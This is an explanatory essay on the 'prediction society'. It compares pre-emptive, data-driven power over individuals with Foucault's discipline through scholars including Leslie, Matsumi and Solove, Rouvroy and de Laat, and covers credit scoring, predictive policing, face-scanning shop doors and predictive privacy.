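# The prediction society: pre-emptive power over individuals and the loss of deviance and difference

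## What do scholars mean by a "prediction society"?

A prediction society organises itself around using data about individuals to predict what they will do, and acts on the predictions in advance. The term has two main uses, which overlap and are easily confused but describe different losses. David Leslie (2020), in *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies*, a report for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, used it to warn of a power that would stop people from deviating before they had begun to. The legal scholars Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove (2025), in *The Prediction Society*, used it for a society in which people lose the ability to author their own future, while the organisations that make predictions gain power over it.

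### A loan application

Most adults have come across this kind of prediction as a credit score. Suppose a woman applies for a loan from a lender that has records of her income, past borrowing and missed payments. Such records come from what scholars call datafication, the process of turning what people do, say and look like into records a computer can process. The lender also has records of many earlier borrowers, including how their loans ended. A statistical model finds patterns in the old records that are associated with default and checks which of them match the applicant's record. The matching patterns make up her profile, which the lender uses to classify her by her resemblance to other people. The model then uses the profile to estimate her chance of defaulting, say 8% within two years.

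That number is a prediction, meaning a computed estimate, usually a probability, of what a person will do or become. It depends on how the lender defines default (one missed payment or three, within one year or five), which the applicant never sees. Engineers call the outcome that a model estimates its target variable. If the lender refuses everyone above 5%, she gets no loan, so she can neither default nor repay. This is pre-emption, which means acting on a prediction before the person has the chance to do the predicted thing or refrain from it.

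In sociology, a norm is the standard of behaviour by which a society judges people normal or deviant. Deviance is any behaviour that departs from the norm, including crime, political dissent and mere oddness. For the lender, the norm is borrowing regularly and paying on time. A person who has used cash all her life departs from it without having done anything wrong.

As Kohl observes in *The Pixelated Person*, trying to predict who will default on a loan, vote for a party or reoffend is not inherently new. The worry about a prediction society concerns what happens when most of life is decided the way lenders decide on loans. *AI's Vision for Society*, a UC Press essay linked to the book *Predicted*, describes this spread as the unspoken aim behind current spending on AI: "that prediction ought to be an organizing principle of society".

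### Deviation stopped at its source

Leslie discusses the prediction society only near the end of the report, in a few paragraphs about whether anyone should use facial recognition at all. Most of the report explains why the technology has worked worst on dark-skinned faces, tracing the fault from photographic film that chemists tuned to light skin to data sets full of white men. It also describes the harm that errors can cause, as when Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family because of a false match. The few paragraphs on the prediction society are not much to base a theory on, and they are hard to understand without the argument that leads up to them.

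The argument starts from software marketed as able to read emotions and character from faces. By 2020 companies were selling it for vetting job candidates, monitoring workers and measuring whether pupils were paying attention. Amazon advertised a system that recognised eight emotions, including fear and confusion, and the US Department of Homeland Security was working on ways to infer intent to harm from visual and physiological signals. Leslie agrees with critics who think such inferences are unsound. A scowl in conversation may follow a social convention and reveal nothing about how the person feels. Someone who knows the person or the situation can often work that out, but the software can only match the scowl to a statistical pattern.

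Leslie then considers what people would lose if institutions relied on such software everywhere. He argues that people become themselves partly through others who interpret them and have to respond to what is particular about them. If automated scoring and steering replaced this, people would end up "algorithmically tempered to adhere behaviourally to the patterns of the past". He compares this with the disciplinary society described by the French philosopher Michel Foucault, in which institutions watch people, compare them with a norm and train them to correct themselves. But discipline needs deviants to correct, and Foucault thought it always left gaps in which people could resist. Leslie suspects that ubiquitous face scanning would close those gaps. In a prediction society, he writes, calculation "preempts deviation and resistance as such and at its embodied source".

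The "embodied source" is a mood or intention as it shows in a person's face or body. Leslie imagines a power that would manage it before it became a plan. This would intervene earlier than the system used by a chain of petrol-station shops in Portland, Oregon, which scanned the faces of night-time customers and unlocked the door only for those who matched nobody on a watchlist of shoplifters and troublemakers. That system relied on a record of past conduct and took away the opportunity to offend. Leslie thinks the power he imagines would work person by person, until uncertainty about each of them had gone or at least been tamed. He calls the drive to annihilate "otherness", meaning both the uniqueness of individuals and the differences between cultures, the defining feature of such a society.

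Leslie calls the passage a horror story and a cautionary tale. It describes a society that might emerge, not Britain or the United States in 2020. In much of the report, he argues against treating the spread of face scanning as inevitable, citing bans in Oakland, San Francisco and Portland, moratoria at Microsoft and Amazon, and a court ruling against the police in South Wales. So pointing out that nobody lives in a prediction society yet does not answer him. But a cautionary tale has to be possible, and the power of the society he describes seems to depend on software that can read emotions from faces, which he has just argued software cannot do.

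The word "tempered" offers him a way around this problem. A job applicant who knows that a camera is scoring her smile will learn to produce the smile that scores well, which makes her more predictable whether or not the software is right about her feelings. But an applicant who watches and corrects herself is doing just what Foucault described, so the claim to have gone beyond discipline looks weaker. An institution could also exclude everyone the software flags, rightly or wrongly. That would prevent deeds without requiring accuracy or self-correction, but it would leave the inner lives of the excluded people much as they were, and so fall far short of stopping deviation at its embodied source.

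Leslie's later work returns to the theme in a less drastic form. Leslie (2022), in *Don't "research fast and break things"*, a chapter on the ethics of studying society with large data sets, reports critics' complaint that companies treat people as "manipulable objects of prediction" when they should regard them as reflective subjects. He repeated the point that November in a lecture to election officials, *Artificial Intelligence and the Heritage of Democratic Equity*. He now describes harms already under way instead of future ones, but they are smaller: nudging, the capture of attention, and workers changing their behaviour because they suspect that someone is watching. He calls the last of these a "panoptic" effect, after the prison design that Foucault used as the emblem of discipline. The lecture does not use the term "prediction society" or repeat the claim that prediction supersedes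 discipline. He also warns against "AI epochalism", the assumption that our own period of datafication is unique, and a sceptic could fairly apply that warning to the 2020 passage.

### Who writes the future

Matsumi and Solove approach the subject from privacy law. Solove writes on his TeachPrivacy blog that the article began in 2011, when he supervised Matsumi's student thesis on predictive technologies. Lawyers use the term "inferences" for the conclusions that companies draw about people from data. Matsumi and Solove think lawmakers have failed to distinguish inferences about the past or present from predictions. If a shop infers from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, the inference is true or false today, and she knows which. A prediction that she will default on a loan is neither, because the event has not happened. They write that predictions "exist in the twilight between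 truth and falsehood".

The distinction matters in practice because privacy law often protects people by letting them correct false records, and nobody can correct a record of something that hasn't happened yet. If the lender refuses the loan, no one finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Matsumi and Solove identify four problems of this sort, including that some forecasts tend to bring about what they predict. They argue that as more decisions rest on predictions, individuals become less able to shape their own futures, while the organisations that build and use predictive systems gain more power to shape the future for everyone.

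Authorship here means that a person's later choices ordinarily decide how a matter turns out, such as whether she repays a loan. Once an organisation has acted on a forecast, those choices can no longer affect the outcome. Solove's favoured example, in a 2026 essay on TeachPrivacy, is a case that the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. The defendant, Loomis, had been sentenced after an algorithm rated him at high risk of reoffending. He objected that the rating came from statistics about other people, so his sentence was not an individual one. The court rejected the challenge because the trial judge had kept the final say. Solove replies that such sentences punish people for crimes that others have committed. His reply is hasty, since a judge with real discretion might have given the score little weight, but it does show the need to find out how far the score determined the decision.

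In the film *Minority Report* (2002), police arrest people for murders that psychics have foreseen. The same essay quotes the article by Matsumi and Solove, who think that we do not live in that world but are "well along the path toward it", because courts already consult risk scores and employers and lenders turn people away over things they have not done. The real practice looks worse to Solove because the film's psychics saw the future, whereas an algorithm's predictions are based only on the past and rest on the assumption that its patterns will persist.

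Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who had long written on the subject, reviewed the draft of Matsumi and Solove's article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews. She found it less original than its title suggests, since most of its points had appeared before, but welcomed it as the possible start of a new conversation in the United States. She also observed that the draft opens by contrasting superstitious prophecy with calculated forecasting, as though calculation had power because it was accurate. The contrast then "crumbles" as Matsumi and Solove show predictions creating the future they predict, a turn Hildebrandt approves of. This brings their account close to Leslie's, since both begin with machines that see ahead and end with institutions that can put a forecast into effect whether or not anyone foresaw anything.

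### Where the two accounts part

Some of the difference between them comes from the verb "predict". In everyday speech it means to forecast. In data science, as philswatton (2026) points out in *Some Complaints About Lepore's If Then, Which I Otherwise Enjoyed*, it means to estimate an unknown quantity, which need not lie in the future. The blog post criticises the historian Jill Lepore's reading of an offer by Simulmatics, an early American data company, to estimate "probable human behaviour" by computer. Lepore took this as an offer to predict the future. The idea of a prediction society is ambiguous in the same way. A system that labels a face "angry" predicts only in the data scientist's sense. By Matsumi and Solove's test, it makes an inference about the present, and the person can at least reply that she is not angry. Inferring an intent to harm falls somewhere in between, since the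 intent would exist now and the harm would come later.

Leslie also fears a different loss from the one that worries Matsumi and Solove. He imagines a population without oddity or defiance, while they fear that people will have less power to shape their own futures. Either loss could happen without the other. The woman who did not get her loan has lost some control over her future, but she may well be as stubborn and eccentric as before. And people who had all come to share the same tastes might still be free to choose their jobs and run their own lives.

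Matsumi and Solove say that power lies with the organisations that develop, deploy and use predictive systems, an answer that a court could use. Leslie names many police forces and vendors elsewhere in his report, but he describes the power in his prediction society as "wholly depersonalised", in keeping with Foucault's view that power has no single owner. This makes it harder to say who should answer for it. *Lecture I* (2024), on governing the "algorithmic city", combines the two accounts in a thought experiment. Its imaginary city, Pre-Emptopolis, has definite rulers who determine in advance what the inhabitants can choose, so people can resist only where the rulers allow it.

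They also disagree about timing, though perhaps less than their tone suggests. Leslie treats the prediction society as a possibility that public debate and local bans might still prevent, while Matsumi and Solove describe a process already under way in courts, banks and hiring offices. Their claim is easier to check because they don't say where the process will end.

### Three claims to test

Behind both accounts stand three claims that evidence and argument can bear on:

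1. Power that works through prediction is new in kind, and not simply discipline, or the insurer's old trade, with faster computers.
2. Such power can work on individuals.
3. It erodes difference and dissent.

Leslie's argument needs all three claims. Matsumi and Solove's needs fewer, because they consider it a loss when someone else determines a person's future, even if the technique is old and people remain as varied as ever. Their argument depends mostly on the second claim, which can mean two things. A system may work because its predictions about a person are accurate, or because an institution acts on them regardless and the person has to live with the result. Poor accuracy would be strong evidence against the first reading but hardly any against the second. The third claim is the easiest to measure, since it implies that people's choices are growing more alike, that people who fit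 no pattern are faring worse, and that fewer people are willing to protest.

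## How does pre-emptive power differ from disciplinary power?

Leslie, like most writers on the subject, compares prediction with discipline, an older kind of power. The claim that prediction is a new kind of power therefore depends partly on what discipline was and how it worked.

### Discipline in four steps

In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault (1977) described disciplinary power, a way of managing people that spread through prisons, armies, schools, hospitals and factories from the seventeenth century onwards. He attributed its success to its simple tools. Supervisors observed people, judged them against a norm, and did both at once in the examination.

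Disciplinary power starts with observation, because a supervisor has to see behaviour to correct it. Timetables, inspections and rows of desks all make people easier to observe. Its emblem was the Panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century, with cells in a ring around a central tower. The guard in the tower can see into every cell, but the prisoners cannot see him or each other.

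Supervisors then compare what they have seen with the norm, which may be a minimum, an average or an ideal. Marks and rankings show people where they stand, and that alone pushes them to conform. Anyone who falls short faces correction. In *The disciplinary power of predictive algorithms*, the philosopher Paul de Laat (2019) gives the example of a soldier who fails a shooting exercise and knows at once that he has to repeat it. Correction could even involve a hearing, as in an orphanage Foucault describes, where a tribunal met every morning to hear reports on the previous day. The accused pupils could defend themselves, witnesses spoke, and the council deliberated before deciding.

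People eventually correct themselves, so the supervisor has little left to do. A prisoner who knows that he is visible, and can't tell when the guard is looking, starts applying the rules to himself. In Foucault's phrase, he "becomes the principle of his own subjection". Discipline therefore needs very few resources, as Foucault remarks in an interview, *The Eye of Power*. A gaze requires no weapons and is less likely than violence to provoke a revolt.

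### Control without correction

According to the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, Foucault did not expect disciplinary societies to last. In *Postscript on the Societies of Control*, Deleuze (1990) argued that the school, the factory, the hospital and the prison were all in terminal crisis, and that "societies of control" were replacing disciplinary ones.

Deleuze compares disciplinary institutions such as the school, the barracks and the factory to moulds. A person went from one to the next and started again from nothing in each. He compares control to a mould that keeps changing shape around the person. Under control, he argues, nobody ever finishes anything, because continuous assessment replaces the examination and merit pay replaces the common wage that a union could fight over.

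Disciplinary institutions identified a person by a signature and by a number that gave his place in the mass. In a society of control, he needs a password, which either gets him in or doesn't. Deleuze calls the person behind the password a "dividual", someone whom an organisation handles as a bundle of separable data rather than as a whole individual. Félix Guattari, his frequent co-author, imagined a city where residents open barriers with an electronic card. The card might let a woman out of her street today and fail tomorrow, or fail only between certain hours, because a computer tracks where everyone is and whether they are allowed to be there. Nobody tries to improve her, and she doesn't need to feel watched or understand the rule, because the barrier will stay shut whatever she thinks.

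Deleuze's essay is shaky as history. He wrote that everyone knew institutions such as schools and prisons were finished, but more than thirty years later most countries still have plenty of them. He also wrote little there about prediction, apart from a remark about a new kind of medicine that singles out "potential sick people" before there is a patient to treat. But the essay separates two things that discipline had combined, controlling what people do and shaping who they are, and a theory of pre-emption needs that separation.

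### Rouvroy on what people could do

The fullest such theory is algorithmic governmentality, developed by the Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy and her co-author Thomas Berns. "Governmentality" is Foucault's term for the ways of steering other people's conduct, and it covers employers and websites as well as states. *The end(s) of critique* (Rouvroy, 2013) explains how the algorithmic version works. Organisations gather data from many unrelated settings, and software finds correlations in it without any theory of why people act as they do. The correlations become profiles, and the organisation adapts a person's surroundings to whatever her profile suggests she might do. No one ever asks her to account for herself. *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation* (Rouvroy and Berns, 2013) adds that statistics of this sort no longer rely on the average man or the norm.

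To show what people lose by this, Rouvroy compares it with law. She borrows from Bentham the idea that a law against theft is two laws. One forbids the public to steal, and the other requires judges to punish those who do. Together they give people a reason to obey but leave them able to disobey. Someone who steals gets a trial, where he can explain himself and his lawyers can dispute what the law means. *Predictive analytics and governance* makes the related point that law deals with the future by giving people rules to guide them, not by forecasting what they will do.

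Rouvroy argues that algorithmic government acts before a person has made a choice that could be judged. In *The Digital Regime of Truth* (2016), her lecture with a reply by the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, she distinguishes pre-emption from prevention. Prevention acts on causes, as when a city tries to reduce theft by reducing poverty. Pre-emption ignores the causes and changes the surroundings so that the theft can't happen. She concludes that the possibility of disobeying "disappears entirely". People then also lose the chance to contest the rule, since nobody breaks it and no case comes to court.

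In the interview *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics*, Rouvroy (2020) gives the example of life insurance. An insurer could search online forums for people seeking help with domestic violence, and refuse to cover them because they are more likely to die young. A woman it turns away has broken no rule, but the company treats her as almost dead already. Rouvroy describes the general aim as reducing "the possible to the probable".

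The theory treats two methods as one, although they affect people differently. An obstacle, such as the refused policy, removes an option but leaves a person free to think about it as she likes. An alert, such as an online shop showing a reader a book to catch her attention, acts on her before she has had time to think but removes no options. A power that did both at once would be formidable, and Rouvroy often writes as though algorithmic governmentality were one, but her examples mostly show one or the other.

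Rouvroy is more convincing when she says that her argument does not depend on whether the predictions are valid, because the woman without insurance is uninsured either way. She is also less bleak than the word "entirely" suggests. In the same lecture, she lists things she thinks no data can capture, including the projects that people in the past never carried out, what people may yet do, and pity. She expects resistance to start there. Stiegler is more confident. He thinks that a system which replaces judgement with calculation is bound to fail, and that people invent the future when accidents and failures happen.

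### Whether the watched person has to know

In *To Preempt a Thief*, a study of predictive policing, the media scholar Mark Andrejevic (2017) argues that the Panopticon, unlike pre-emption, works only on people who know about it. Shopping malls fix smoked plastic domes to the ceiling so that customers will see them. Police have slowed traffic for a while by parking a patrol car with a uniformed mannequin at the wheel, but drivers who don't notice the car, or don't care, won't slow down.

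Pre-emptive surveillance can be secret but has to cover everyone, unlike disciplinary surveillance, which can be patchy as long as people know about it. Police trying to stop a crime before it happens gain nothing by telling the suspect that they are watching, but they need far more data because they don't know in advance who the suspect is. Andrejevic quotes Gus Hunt, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, who explained that the agency tries to collect everything and keep it forever because nobody can connect dots they don't have.

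Andrejevic compares the shift from disciplinary to pre-emptive power with the shift from the Cold War to the war on terror. Deterrence assumes an enemy who understands a threat and can hold back, while pre-emption assumes one who can't or won't, and so must be struck first. He sees the same attitude in PredPol, a company that sells crime forecasts to American police forces and adapted some of its models from the study of earthquake aftershocks, which can't be deterred.

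Andrejevic's own cases look more traditional than the theory. Chicago's police used software to draw up a "heat list" of roughly 400 people supposedly most likely to be involved in violence. An officer then visited one of them, 22-year-old Robert McDaniel, at home and warned him to stay out of trouble because the police were watching. The police used a forecast to choose McDaniel, but the warning was ordinary discipline, as Andrejevic recognises. In Santa Cruz, California, an officer eating lunch in a car park on his shift's list of likely crime spots saw two women trying to break into cars and arrested them. This was an ordinary arrest, made in a well-chosen place. Neither case is close to the world Rouvroy describes, in which people can no longer disobey.

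Andrejevic grants that total monitoring can still discipline people, since those who learn of it may start to police themselves, but he says this is not its purpose. Purposes are hard to observe, though, and an institution can have several. It is easier to observe whether the institution responds to a forecast by warning the person, which relies on her to change, or by locking her out, which does not.

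### Leslie's argument, premise by premise

Leslie goes further than Rouvroy or Andrejevic, since he thinks that a prediction society would leave no room for resistance at all. His argument is compressed into a page or so, but it seems to run as follows:

1. Discipline works by finding deviants and correcting them, so a disciplinary society must always have some deviation in it.
2. Where people can deviate they can also resist, and sometimes they change the norm.
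3. Prediction, applied to everyone's moods and intentions, aims to remove deviation from each person before it appears.
4. Therefore a prediction society would close the room for resistance that discipline leaves open.

"The prediction society" compares discipline as it really worked with prediction as it would work if it were perfect. Foucault's prisons contained deviants partly because prisons are bad at reforming people. They aimed to produce prisoners who corrected themselves before doing anything wrong, and a Panopticon that fully succeeded would have had nobody left to punish. If a perfect prediction society has no room for resistance, neither does a perfect disciplinary one. We need a reason to think that real predictive institutions won't leave gaps if real disciplinary ones do.

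Prediction, like discipline, depends on deviation. Leslie reasons that discipline depends on it by its very logic and that prediction does not. But as de Laat notes in passing, engineers can train a model to tell deviants from everyone else only if they have enough recorded examples of both. A society that had abolished theft would have no new thieves for its models to learn from. Its institutions would keep searching for people who resembled earlier thieves, and anyone who thought of a new way to steal would have a good chance of evading them.

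An institution may also aim to remove deviation without succeeding. Leslie's argument that it can succeed relies on emotion-reading software, which he himself thinks is unsound. Without the software, one can still argue more modestly that an institution can take away someone's opportunity to deviate in a particular place without first changing the person, which discipline could not do.

### The shop door

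The locked door in Portland is a good test of this modest version. Leslie introduces it as an example of creeping face surveillance, before he discusses the prediction society, and does not call it predictive. But it does show a business acting before an offence happens.

Suppose a man who once stole from a shop in the Jacksons chain walks up to it at midnight. He may want to buy milk or to steal again. If the only safeguard is the law against theft, the door is open, and he knows the law and can choose whether to obey it. If he steals and is caught, prosecutors must prove what he did, and he can answer them.

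If the shop adds a guard and a visible camera, the man sees the camera, works out his chances and probably pays for the milk. He can still steal, although the guard will come after him. After enough visits he may stop thinking about stealing altogether. This is the intended effect of discipline, and it works through his own decisions.

The face scanner makes his decisions irrelevant. It matches him to the watchlist and the door stays locked, so he can neither steal nor show that he wasn't going to. This works even if he feels no fear or shame and doesn't know why the door won't open. According to Leslie, the shop scanned everyone without getting their consent or being open about it, and sent the data to a company server in Idaho. A stranger who looked like the thief would also be locked out, with no obvious way to correct the mistake.

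The door is a poor example of prediction, however. Jacksons kept this man out because of something he had done, or that staff believed he had done. A shopkeeper who tapes photographs of banned customers behind the till does much the same thing, more slowly. The list does imply a forecast that people who have stolen will steal again, but nobody calculated it, and it doesn't depend on the man's resemblance to other people. His exclusion could be seen as a punishment, and it may even discipline other customers if they know about the list and want to stay off it.

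For full pre-emption, the shop would have to replace its watchlist with a model that scored each customer on her resemblance to past shoplifters, and unlock the door only for those with low scores. A student who had never stolen anything might then be locked out because of her age, the time of day and the way she was walking. The thief on the watchlist can say that he has changed, or that the shop has the wrong man. The student would be worse off in this respect, because she has no offence to deny or regret and can only insist that she wasn't going to steal anything.

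Even so, both can still resist by shopping elsewhere, covering their faces or complaining to the council. Portland's ban on facial recognition meant that Jacksons would have to wind its system down. The potential spread of such doors ought to worry people more. The vendor, Blue Line Technology, was marketing the same product to housing complexes, hospitals, banks and schools across the United States, with an option for businesses to share their watchlists. Being kept out of one petrol-station shop is a nuisance, but someone whom the same list also kept out of his bank and his hospital would be living in something close to Guattari's city. More doors and shared lists could bring this about without any improvement in the forecasting.

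### De Laat's objection

De Laat thinks the contrast is overblown. He disagrees with surveillance scholars, such as Rouvroy, who hold that institutions used to discipline individuals and now manage the risks that groups present, with individuals reduced to data. He argues that in most settings where institutions use prediction, they still discipline individuals in the way Foucault described.

He begins with the target variable. An institution decides what makes someone a bad borrower or a suspicious passenger, sometimes after long argument (banks have struggled over how to define creditworthiness). Engineers then build a model to reproduce that distinction as accurately as they can, not to discover it. The norm therefore exists before the data. Banks wanted borrowers to repay long before they had computers, and they use the model to hold people to the same standard.

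The model therefore sorts the normal from the deviant. Some of the scholars de Laat criticises had claimed that risk managers no longer bother to separate criminals from honest citizens. He finds this claim curious, because the software is meant to separate good credit risks from bad ones, or terrorists from other passengers.

He also argues that pre-emptive power still targets individuals. Training a model breaks people up into data, but a bank then uses the model to make a decision about one applicant. Profiling used to place people in broad high-risk groups, whereas newer models give each person a separate probability. Someone with a bad score faces the kind of scrutiny that suspects have always faced, such as questions at the airport, stricter loan terms or closer police supervision. Sanctions may follow, and sometimes the institution skips the scrutiny and simply refuses the loan or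 parole.

De Laat argues that the system now reaches further because institutions buy and exchange data, so a person's behaviour in one place can count against her in another. He calls this a "Polypanopticon", many Panopticons coupled together. Discipline can also start earlier. Ordinary discipline starts only when someone breaks the norm or is visibly about to, while predictive discipline starts as soon as she seems likely to break it at some point in the future. He treats predictive discipline as a second layer that strengthens the first, much as discipline itself once spread into older institutions and strengthened them.

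De Laat's objection is convincing against the idea that data-driven government has no norm, although he and Rouvroy don't mean quite the same thing by the word. A norm can be an average or a standard, and a lender's model may enforce a standard of repayment without referring to the average borrower. They also have different systems in mind. Rouvroy is writing about data mining that looks for patterns without a starting question, and de Laat about models trained on a target variable. He exempts marketing from his argument because companies try to win customers over and cannot command them. Many of Rouvroy's examples, such as recommendations and alerts, fall within that exemption. His objection is therefore strong against her account of banks, police and border guards, but does not apply to most of what she says about online shops.

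### Can the scored person learn the norm?

Rouvroy has a good reply even in the case of banks and police. Discipline relies on people knowing the norm. Rouvroy says that visible surveillance produces norms people can broadly understand, so they can compare their behaviour with them and adjust it. A person scored by software usually can't do this, because she doesn't know what counted against her.

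De Laat concedes almost all of this. The soldier who missed the target knew why he had failed and what to do next, whereas someone with a bad score knows only that she has apparently failed already. The institution may guard its model as a trade secret, and with many models even an expert could not explain a given score. The model may also rely on signs that nobody would guess. For example, paying cash for an air ticket may mark a passenger as a possible terrorist, and giving generously to charity may bring on a tax audit. De Laat calls the situation Kafkaesque because people come under suspicion without ever hearing the charge. He expects them to respond by guessing at the signs and censoring themselves, while Rouvroy thinks that hidden monitoring may make people conform less. Evidence about how people behave is needed to settle which of them is right.

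The concession weakens his argument more than he admits. Two of the four steps in Foucault's account, observation and comparison with a norm, continue much as before. But people cannot correct a fault without knowing what it is, so self-correction becomes guesswork. An institution that observes people, grades them and excludes some, with no interest in whether they improve, has kept only the first half of discipline.

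How much people know about what counts against them varies, though. An airline passenger knows the norm, that he mustn't blow up the plane, but not that a one-way ticket looks suspicious. Borrowers are often somewhere in between, since most know that missed payments will hurt them but few know what else will. De Laat also mentions techniques that could tell a rejected applicant how her data would have had to differ for her to be accepted. If lenders used them widely, applicants could change their behaviour to fit what lenders want. This would be fairer than secrecy, but it would also make prediction work more like discipline, because people would know the norm and could adjust to it. The same remedy is therefore unlikely to satisfy both those who object that prediction gives no reasons and those who object that it makes everyone conform.

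### Whose discretion?

On a third view, the important change is that prediction moves discretion from the person being predicted to the people who use the prediction. Discretion here means the everyday ability to decide what one's own situation is and what to do about it. A warehouse worker may know that she is slow this week because her back hurts and that she will make up the time later. If her manager relies on a forecast of her productivity, he decides from the forecast what sort of week she is having. To make her work more predictable, he also changes her shifts and targets as the forecast changes, which lets him plan further ahead but leaves her less able to plan her own life.

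This account has the advantage of holding whether or not the forecast is accurate, and whether or not she ever corrects herself. It also makes prediction part of a long history, since drills and timetables took decisions away from soldiers and factory workers too, and gave them to whoever kept the records. The account therefore doesn't support the claim that prediction breaks with discipline, but it explains why de Laat and Rouvroy can both be right about the same loan. The bank is enforcing its old norm, as de Laat says, and the applicant has lost the chance to explain the gap in her payments to someone who could take it into account, as Rouvroy says.

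The staff who are supposed to act on the predictions keep some discretion. Rouvroy suspects that they won't keep it for long, because a judge who releases a prisoner against the software's advice takes personal responsibility for anything the prisoner does next. But *The uberization of policing* (2020), a study of how police officers work with predictive software, found that many of them knew a good deal about its errors and the bias in its data. They had grown sceptical, and a few were reluctant to use it at all. Such officers still decide for themselves how far to trust a prediction, so the system is not fully automatic, but this gives no discretion to the people they police.

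### Difference of kind or degree

The table compares law, discipline and pre-emption as pure types. Most real institutions mix them, as the Chicago police did.

| | Law | Discipline | Pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A deed that someone has done | A person's conduct and habits | A deed that someone might do |
| Timing | Rule announced before, judgement after | Continuous, with correction after each lapse | Before the deed |
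| What the person knows | The rule and the charge | The norm and how she falls short of it | Often neither the signs nor the score |
| Room for refusal | She can break the rule and defend herself in court | She can disobey and take the correction, or pretend to conform | None over the deed itself, though she can evade or oppose the system |

Pre-emptive power acts earlier than disciplinary power, but the difference looks like one of degree. Institutions have long taken an interest in people before they offend. In lectures that de Laat discusses, Foucault described court psychiatrists who searched a defendant's life to show that he had resembled his crime before he committed it. De Laat warns against reading these psychiatrists as early data scientists. They assumed that the defendant was guilty and worked backwards, which is always easy, while a model has to pick out future offenders from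 a crowd of people, most of whom will never offend. Prediction is therefore harder, but it shares the psychiatrists' wish to find the criminal before the crime.

Acting on risk without correcting anyone is also old. In another lecture, Foucault discussed smallpox in the eighteenth century, when officials began to compare how often different groups caught the disease. According to figures that de Laat repeats, newborn children had a 2 in 3 chance of catching it, against 1 in 8 for the population as a whole. Officials used inoculation to bring the highest rates down towards the general one, without judging the children or training them to behave better. Foucault called this kind of power "security", and Rouvroy and Berns acknowledge that algorithmic governmentality is quite close to it. So what they describe is very different from the prison in *Discipline and Punish*, but Foucault had already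 written about something much more like it. Insurers exercise a similar kind of power when they set prices by group, without much concern for whether their customers become better people. Prediction is more precise, because it lets a lender single out one applicant rather than a whole group such as newborns.

Disciplinary and pre-emptive power differ in kind in what they require of the person. Discipline succeeds only if she changes what she does, whereas pre-emption can succeed even if she hasn't changed and doesn't know that anything has happened. A wall or a locked door can do this too. But an ordinary lock keeps out everyone without a key, while a predictive system lets an institution decide whom to let in, separately for each person and from one hour to the next.

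Whether a prediction disciplines or pre-empts someone depends on how the institution uses it. Suppose a lender tells a woman her credit score, and she spends a year paying every bill early to raise it. She has gone through all four of Foucault's steps and become a more orderly borrower. Her neighbour has the same score, but the lender only uses it to leave him off the list of people who receive its cheapest offer. He doesn't change his habits or feel watched, and he can't appeal because he never learns that there was an offer.

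## How is a prediction about one person made, and how accurate is it?

A refused loan or a locked door affects a person even if the forecast behind it was wrong. Accuracy still matters, because prediction would be a far more alarming power if institutions could tell what a particular person will do. Judging whether they can requires some idea of how they calculate a number for one person.

### From many records to one decision

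Suppose a city wants to predict which residents will commit a violent offence in the next two years. Its analysts first choose a target variable. Some violence goes unnoticed, so they settle for arrests. The model therefore estimates who will be arrested, which is not quite the same as who will be violent.

Next the analysts train the model. They take the records of people who lived in the city some years ago (age, address, earlier arrests and other data the city holds) and add what happened to each person over the following two years. An algorithm adjusts a formula until its estimates are as close as possible to those known outcomes. The analysts can then enter the record of someone whose outcome is not yet known, such as a 24-year-old called Daniel, who need not be in the training data, and the formula returns an estimate, say 0.04.

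Daniel's score means that about four in a hundred people with records like his get arrested. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) points out that everyone with the same recorded features gets the same prediction, and that the best a model can do for them is to give the group's average outcome. The score can therefore be exactly right about the group and still leave open whether Daniel will be arrested.

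City officials still have to decide what to do with the score, so they set a threshold and act on everyone above it, perhaps with a police visit. The philosopher and mathematician Mühlhoff (2025), in *The Ethics of AI*, calls this step the "prediction gap". He gives the example of a defendant with a 65% chance of reoffending. A court cannot both release the man and lock him up, so it picks the more likely outcome and treats him as though it knew he would reoffend, which takes away his chance to be an exception.

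Mühlhoff traces the problem to two ideas of probability. Frequentists define probability as how often something happens over many repetitions, so it gives no information about a single case. Bayesians define it as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about a single case and which shows how much it would be rational to bet. Mühlhoff argues that machine learning has brought a shift from the frequentist view to the Bayesian one, and that institutions now place bets on people.

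The comparison with betting is apt, but his account of the gap doesn't fit most thresholds. A lender that refuses everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 5% still expects an applicant at 8% to repay. It refuses her because one default costs more than the profit on several good loans. The lender has calculated that wrongly refusing her loses it little money, which is different from mistaking a probability for a fact. She has no say in that calculation, although she bears most of the loss if it is wrong about her.

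### Other people's data

Mühlhoff argues that prediction makes privacy, in the usual sense of control over information about oneself, much less useful. A company can infer what a person declines to reveal. On a social network, everyone leaves a record of likes and posts, and a small share of users also state their sexual orientation. On a platform the size of Facebook, that share is many millions of people. The company can train a model on their data and use it to estimate the orientation of everyone who left the question blank. Kosinski and colleagues showed in 2013 that software could estimate orientation, religion, political views and drug use from Facebook likes. By Matsumi and Solove's test, these are inferences about the present, but a company can use the same procedure to predict a future default or illness.

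Mühlhoff says such a company violates "predictive privacy". This happens when someone predicts personal information about a person without her knowledge or against her will, and others could treat her differently as a result. He compares it with two older threats. The first is a hacker breaking into a file that contains the victim's data. The second is someone identifying the victim in a published "anonymised" file. In the 1990s the student Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's medical records this way, by matching the published records of state employees with the voter register. Both threats require a file that includes the victim's data, whereas a company can make predictions about a person who isn't in its training data.

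A company can build such a model through advertising without anyone noticing. Suppose researchers pay a platform to find volunteers for a trial of a diabetes treatment. The platform shows the advertisement to some users, records who clicks, and retrains its model to find more people like them. People with diabetes are more likely to click, so the platform can gradually use the model to estimate who has diabetes, even among users who never saw the advertisement. Mühlhoff cites a study that recruited cannabis users through Facebook, in which the targeting was poor at first but improved sharply within days. He thinks it is safe to assume that platforms will reuse such models for insurance or hiring, but the cannabis study shows only that they could.

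He compares the data that people give away to car exhaust, because most of the harm falls on others. But he notes that the air would be much cleaner if half of all drivers stopped driving, whereas if half of all users stopped sharing data, the other half's data would usually be enough to train the model. A Dutch forecasting contest, described below, supports this. Its best model for government records gained little from training on more than about 100,000 people, although data on 4 million were available.

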